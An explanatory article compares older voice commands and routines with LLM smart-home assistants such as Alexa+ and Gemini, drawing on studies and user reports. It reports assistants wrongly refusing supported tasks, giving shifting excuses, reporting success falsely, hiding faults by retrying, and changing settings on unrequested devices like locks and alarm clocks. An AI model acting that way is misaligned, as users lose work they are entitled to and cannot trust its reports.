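"Turn on the kitchen light" can fail in an older assistant if the recogniser writes "chicken" for "kitchen", if the bulb is offline, or if the light has a name the command template doesn't cover. According to Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements*, until Google changed this in Gemini for Home, the command "turn on the lights" could leave a lamp called "Table Glow" off because its name doesn't contain the word "light". The user gets an error or silence, and gets the same result the next evening, but renaming the lamp fixes the problem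 permanently.

An AI assistant can fail for most of the same reasons as narrow automation, since it also depends on a recogniser, a list of devices and a working bulb. Its language model also has to write the tool call, and it may write a wrong one or none. Google (2026) announced in May that it had reduced cases in which Gemini "mistakenly claims it cannot perform a supported task", such as controlling lights. To the user, such a refusal resembles the old "I don't understand", but it is much less informative because the same words may work a minute later.

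Device names cause a different problem. *The problems with AI in the smart home* reports that when The Verge's reviewer of Alexa+ said "turn on Liv", meaning her mosquito repellent system, Alexa+ tried to show her a live stream from her cameras. A command template with "Liv" on its device list would have matched the name without having to interpret it.

Older assistants do worse than newer ones with a request like "Make it cosy in here". An older assistant has no template for it and rejects it, unless someone has already made a routine called "cosy". It then runs that routine exactly, perhaps dimming the lamps to 30 percent and setting the heating to 21 degrees, even in July or while someone needs the light to chop onions.

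A language model can work out a plan without any preparation. Tuohy reports that Alexa+ responded to "I want it dimmer in here and warmer" by adjusting both the lights and the thermostat. For her doctoral thesis, Hewitt gave an open-weight model 40 requests about mood or preference in a simulated home. Its plans were relevant for 67.5 percent of the requests and partly relevant for another 2.5 percent. For the remaining 30 percent, the model refused or did something irrelevant. A template matcher without suitable routines would have scored close to zero.

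But a vague request can lead a model to write settings for many devices. When Hewitt asked three models to simulate a library on the moon, one wrote new settings for six devices, another for five, and the third for 24, including both door locks, the washing machine and the alarm clock. Some of these settings may only have repeated the current state. Even so, a person who asked for a cosy room would not expect the reply to include settings for the alarm clock, and might not notice until the next morning.

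### What the old systems got wrong

People who miss the old assistants tend to remember the commands that worked. Scientific American's *Alexa, How Do We Take Our Relationship to the Next Level?* describes assistants that needed formal, carefully spoken requests and very little background noise. Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 users of such assistants for *"Like Having a Really Bad PA"* (2016) and found that the users' expectations differed greatly from what the products could do.

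Users also had to find the right wording themselves. *Patterns for How Users Overcome Obstacles in Voice User Interfaces* (Myers, Furqan and colleagues, 2018) reports on 12 people using a calendar by voice. Misinterpreted speech was the most common obstacle, and people tended to guess another phrase instead of using the on-screen help. Rephrasing works well with a template matcher once the user knows a listed phrase, but finding one can take several attempts.

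The old products also changed over time. The Consumer Reports reviewer who liked Alexa+ had found that the original Alexa grew buggier and less reliable over the years, and he had begun moving his devices to other systems before the upgrade arrived. The original Alexa's code followed rules, but Amazon ran it on its own servers and could change or neglect it.

Routines fail when the people who write them leave something out. In *5 reasons why the 'smart home' is still stupid*, Higginbotham (2015) describes lights that came on at about 6 p.m. and again at 7 a.m. for several days after she returned from a holiday. The system was probably still following a schedule meant for an empty house, and the regular timing made that cause easy to guess.

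Mistakes in rules can be much harder to find when they involve timing. For example, the rule "if it is after 10 p.m., turn off the television" could mean switching it off once, at ten o'clock, or switching it off again whenever someone turns it on later that night. Huang and Cakmak found in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (2015) that people interpret such rules inconsistently, and that some make mistakes when they write rules to produce a given behaviour.

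Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019) followed this up in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*. They identified ten classes of bug and asked 153 people to predict what a system would do under ready-made rules. Half of the rules contained a bug, and most classes of bug made the behaviour harder to predict correctly. One commonly omitted rule is the reversal. For example, a rule turns on a heater when the room is cold, but no rule turns it off. Two rules can also contradict each other, for example if one opens a window when the room is hot and the other closes it when it rains.

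Software applies a fixed rule consistently, but the rule's owner can't always predict the result. The difference from an AI assistant is that someone can read the rule, work out what it does and correct it. The participants were predicting on paper what strangers' rules would do, whereas someone who sees her own heater running at noon has an additional clue.

### The two patterns compared

| | Older voice command | Routine or schedule | AI assistant |
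|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a failure | A misheard word, or a phrase or name the list lacks | A mistake in the rule, or a day its author didn't foresee | Misheard words and missing devices, but also wrong guesses, lost instructions and chance |
| Does it repeat? | Usually, if the user repeats the same words | Yes, whenever the same conditions return | Sometimes |
| Can the user see it? | Usually at once | Often only later, since nobody may be there when the rule runs | Not always, since the assistant may report success |
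| How far can the damage spread? | As far as one command's fixed action | To the devices in the rule, and to other rules it sets off | To anything its tools can reach |
| Does rephrasing help? | Yes, once the user finds a listed phrase | No, the user has to change the rule | Often, but the new phrase may fail another day |
| How do people repair it? | They learn the phrase or rename the device | They edit the rule | They correct the assistant, or its maker changes the model, tools or checks |

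The AI assistant does best in the last two rows, at least in the short term. Hewitt took commands that a model had got wrong and added one brief correction to each. In one case, a user had asked to go back two channels on the television, and the model had set the channel to −2. After the correction "you need to do the calculation", it worked out that two below 17 is 15. An older assistant would have made the user start again. These are chosen examples, though, and one repair only half worked, leaving the washing machine switched on but paused. The correction is also lost when the conversation ends unless the software saves it, whereas a change to an automation rule remains in place.

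The damage described in the table row depends heavily on what the maker allows the assistant to do. An assistant whose only tool is a light switch can do no more harm than a template. The cases of deleted mail and unwanted purchases involved assistants with access to inboxes and credit cards.

### Lessons from control rooms and cockpits

Engineers and psychologists studied problems with automation long before voice assistants existed. The best-known account, *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is mainly about industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the system and take over when it fails. Automation makes people worse at both tasks. People can't pay close attention for long to a display on which almost nothing happens, and their skills fade without practice, so the operator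 takes over in the most difficult situations with little recent practice.

A user who supervises an assistant while it sorts 2,000 emails has the same dull job as Bainbridge's operator. Better automation makes this worse, because people have even less reason to look when failures are rarer.

Loss of skill is also a problem with AI assistants, but a milder one. The Verge's reviewer recalls that her husband, who had never made an Alexa routine, asked Alexa+ to turn the lights off at ten every night, and it worked. If the lights one day go off at the wrong time, he may not know where to find the routine or how to edit it, but he can still use the wall switch. Household tasks usually have a simple manual alternative, unlike running a chemical plant.

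Her remedy works less well for AI assistants in the home. Plant operators can practise manual control on simulators as part of their job, but families won't practise handling a failed heating schedule.

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to control. An agent can hide faults in the same way when it retries failed calls or works around them. The user sees a finished task and doesn't find out about the expired password that will make the next task fail.

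*Automation Surprises* (1997), by Sarter, Woods and Billings, describes how the automation in highly automated aircraft can do something the crew didn't expect. Often it is in a different mode from the one they have in mind, so the same input has a different effect. The likeliest explanation of a 1992 Airbus crash near Strasbourg, for instance, is that the crew entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where that meant 3,300 feet per minute, a far steeper descent.

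Sarter and colleagues stress that crews need to see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Users of AI assistants need this too, but for a partly different reason. A cockpit system tends to surprise people by changing modes with too little feedback, while an AI assistant gives plenty of feedback in fluent sentences, some of which are false. More feedback from the assistant would help only if it came from a check on the device.

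Training pilots in an autopilot's modes works because the autopilot follows rules, so a pilot who knows the mode and the input can predict what the aircraft will do. A user who knows the state of an AI assistant can only make a good guess at what it will do, so training can't remove all the surprises. The lesson about modes matters much more when a product contains two assistants, as Google's does.

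### The Verge's report, a year later

In December 2025 Tuohy wrote that the new assistants had lost basic functions that the old ones performed well. That morning she had asked Alexa+ to run a coffee routine on her Bosch machine, and it replied that it couldn't. It had not run the routine reliably since she upgraded, and it gave a different reason almost every time. Lights, timers, weather and music were similarly inconsistent for her, and many users had posted the same complaints in online forums. The old assistants had often frustrated her, but they would generally turn on the lights if she used the exact names. She also liked a lot about Alexa+ and had made it her smart-home software pick of the year.

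Riedl attributed these failures to the randomness in a language model's output and to the model's need to compose a tool call, whereas older assistants only waited for a keyword. He said companies accept this because they want assistants that can chain several services together, which templates could never do.

Dhruv Jain, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, said his research had also found the newer assistants less reliable. He thinks the new technology will never be as accurate at these tasks as the old, which he describes as "a 100 percent accurate non-probabilistic model". That description overstates the accuracy of the old assistants, which misheard people and also relied on statistical models. But he raises a fair question about whether a wider range of abilities is worth some loss of accuracy on simple commands.

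Randomness probably explains the changing excuses better than it explains the missing coffee, because a routine that fails most mornings suggests a lasting fault. The Verge's October article mentions one such fault. Alexa+ didn't recognise some of the writer's old routines, so she had to rebuild them. Moving to any new software can cause this problem. Tuohy's article doesn't establish which fault affected her coffee machine.

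Later reports suggest that Google's products are recovering slowly. In February, Android Authority (2026) found that Google's promise of better reliability was still largely unfulfilled. Hundreds of users had complained about Gemini, the older Google Assistant or both, and some said their routines would not run. Google's notes for April and May describe fixes for several of these faults, including commands that interfered with routines and alarms set with a.m. and p.m. swapped.

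In October, *Survey shows dropping Assistant for Gemini was one of Google's biggest blunders* (Walker, 2026) reported a reader poll with more than 1,300 votes.

| Experience since Gemini replaced Google Assistant | Share |
|---|---|
| A downgrade | 42% |
| A mixed bag | 20.9% |
| Good at "AI tasks" but struggles with basic commands | 16.3% |
| An improvement | 13% |
| Haven't used it | 7.8% |

The poll covered phones and cars as well as speakers, and unhappy readers were more likely to vote, so it measures annoyance better than failure. Still, about one in six voters chose the same complaint Tuohy had made ten months earlier.

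Coverage of Gemini for Home became more positive in November. On the 12th, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) still described lights and timers as recurring headaches. Eleven days later, *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) described a Reddit user who had put off the upgrade, expecting it to go badly, and was impressed by how quickly the lights responded. In December, *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* (Grush, 2026) described a rocky start. Grush wrote that even his older Google speakers had improved dramatically after the late-November updates, though one cheap smart plug had stopped working altogether.

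Tuohy's account therefore looks right for its time but is now too negative about Google's own speakers. The evidence for both the decline and the improvement is informal, since nobody in these reports counted successes before and after. Alexa+ has less in its favour, since it got about half of the tasks wrong in Pogue's August 2026 session.

Households won't be able to keep the old system as a fallback. Grush notes that a home can't return to Google Assistant after the upgrade, and Google will end Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027, according to *Poll* (Walker, 2026). The old software is already getting worse in places. Grush's JBL smart display, which stayed on Assistant after he upgraded the household, now says more often that it didn't understand him, although it still handles basic commands.

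### Two assistants in one speaker

If templates are better at commands and language models at conversation, a product could use each for what it does well. Google applies a version of this idea with two forms of Gemini. In Gizmodo's *Voice Assistants Are Begging for a Do-Over* (2025), Anish Kattukaran, who runs Google's Home and Nest products, said simple commands have to "work 10 out of 10 times". "Hey Google" therefore reached a more constrained Gemini for lights, timers and music. "Hey Google, let's chat" started Gemini Live, which was better at open conversation but couldn't control anything in the home.

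Ten out of ten is a weak test, since an assistant that fails 7 percent of the time would pass it about half the time. Google has not published a success rate for either half of the design. The constrained half is still a language model, so the design limits what can go wrong but does not restore the old fixed matching. The only figure Google gives is for speed. In April 2026, a simpler way of processing device commands saved up to 1.5 seconds.

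Amazon chose to have a single assistant, Alexa+, both chat and control the home, although it too uses several models. Panos Panay, Amazon's head of devices, told The Verge that the language model makes sure "it calls the right API". Users don't have to remember which assistant they are speaking to, but they have no simpler one to use when Alexa+ fails.

Google is now moving in Amazon's direction. Keverenge reports that in late November it began letting Gemini Live set timers and control devices during a conversation. This removes an inconvenient gap between the two modes, but it also gives the more creative model the jobs that Google originally kept away from it. Meeting the 10-out-of-10 standard will therefore depend on how well that model has been constrained. Riedl told Tuohy that nobody has really worked out how to train a model to know when to be precise and when to allow randomness.

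### Fixed commands first, language model second

Home Assistant still uses true template matching. According to its *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025), Assist tries each request first, and only those it can't match go to a language model. "Turn on the kitchen light" matches a fixed command, while "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" goes to the model. The two share recent history, so after Assist has carried out "Add milk to my shopping list", the model can interpret "Add rice".

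Narrow automation's main advantage is speed. Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* (2024) argued that nobody should have to wait eight seconds for a light. Small models that run inside the home are still slow. *On-Device LLMs for Home Assistant* (2025) reports an average of five to six seconds per query, with accuracy of around 80 to 86 percent on messy human requests and unfamiliar commands.

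The shared set of actions matters as much as the order. Home Assistant let language models use the same intents as its template matcher, which cover controlling devices and asking about them but not administrative tasks such as managing devices. A model that misinterprets "tidy up the bedroom devices" may turn off a lamp, but it can't delete the lamp from the system. Users also choose which devices the assistant can reach, so they can exclude the front door.

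### A fixed check after the model

Hewitt's design reverses the order. The language model interprets every request, and her rule-based gatekeeper then checks the model's output against a list of the home's devices, their settings and the values each setting accepts. Heating, for example, can be set from 14 to 35 degrees. If only part of a plan breaks the rules, the gatekeeper blocks only that part.

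She played 390 recorded commands to the complete system, some with a television, music or household activity in the background. With the larger of two models, the final result was valid for 82 percent of the commands, including those where doing nothing was correct, such as a request for a temperature outside the limits. The gatekeeper intervened on about 9 percent of the commands, because of 16 values the device didn't accept, 12 invented settings, 5 numbers out of range and 2 invented devices. The system took 2.7 seconds on average, including a one-second wait to check that the speaker had finished.

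About 18 percent of the results were still wrong after the check. In an earlier test, a model that was asked to guard the home switched on the camera, locked the front door and left the garage unlocked. The gatekeeper would have accepted this, because "unlocked" is a valid state for a garage door.

The check can also block useful actions. One speaker asked the system to lock a bay window that could only open and close. The model wrote "locked" and the check rejected it, although closing the window would have been a sensible response. Hewitt suggests translating near misses into permitted values, or sending the error back to the model for another try, which would take longer and might loop. The household also has to keep the list up to date. If someone forgot to add a new lamp, the check would reject commands for it, just as an old template would.

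### When a request goes to the wrong half

An assistant that combines fixed commands with a language model has to choose which one handles each request, and that choice can be wrong even when both work. Home Assistant met this problem early. Its *Speech-to-Phrase brings voice home* (2025) introduced a setting called "prefer handling commands locally", which makes the software try the fixed commands before the language model.

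The setting doesn't always have that effect. In June 2026 a user posted a log to the project's forum, in the thread *Having trouble setting timers vie Voice PE recently*. The setting was on and the recogniser had correctly transcribed "Set the timer for six minutes", but the request still went to a language model, which replied that it couldn't set timers. In *Conversation agent ignoring "Prefer handling locally"*, another user described asking the assistant for the attic temperature. The fixed matcher alone answered correctly at once, but the combined system took 30 seconds and gave a long, wrong answer.

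A third report, *“Prefer handling commands locally” during continued conversation*, describes a mode error of the kind Sarter and colleagues studied. The fixed commands reportedly work when the user starts a conversation, but the software skips them once the language model is handling it, so the same sentence fails as a follow-up. Google had a related problem, and its April notes describe Gemini as better at telling a new command from a continuation of the last one.

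Sometimes the fixed half causes the delay. In the forum thread *Why "Prefer handling commands locally" increases the time from ~2.5s to ~52s?*, one user reported that a Romanian command took about 2.5 seconds with the language model alone and about 52 seconds with local handling switched on. Someone who replied suspected a problem in parsing the Romanian sentence. These are individual reports from people seeking help on a forum, so they don't show how often requests go wrong.

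A little arithmetic shows how often would be too often. Suppose the fixed half gets a share $a$ of simple commands right, the language model alone would get $b$ right, and the software sends a share $e$ of them to the wrong half, where a share $w$ succeed anyway. The combined design is better for simple commands only if

$$(1-e)\,a + e\,w > b$$

If, for illustration, $a$ is 99 percent, $b$ is 95 percent, and commands sent to the wrong half always fail, the software can misdirect at most 4 percent of commands before the advantage disappears. If the wrong half succeeds 80 percent of the time, the limit rises to 21 percent. Makers can therefore gain a lot by giving the language model the same working timer as the fixed commands, so that a misdirected request still has a good chance of success.
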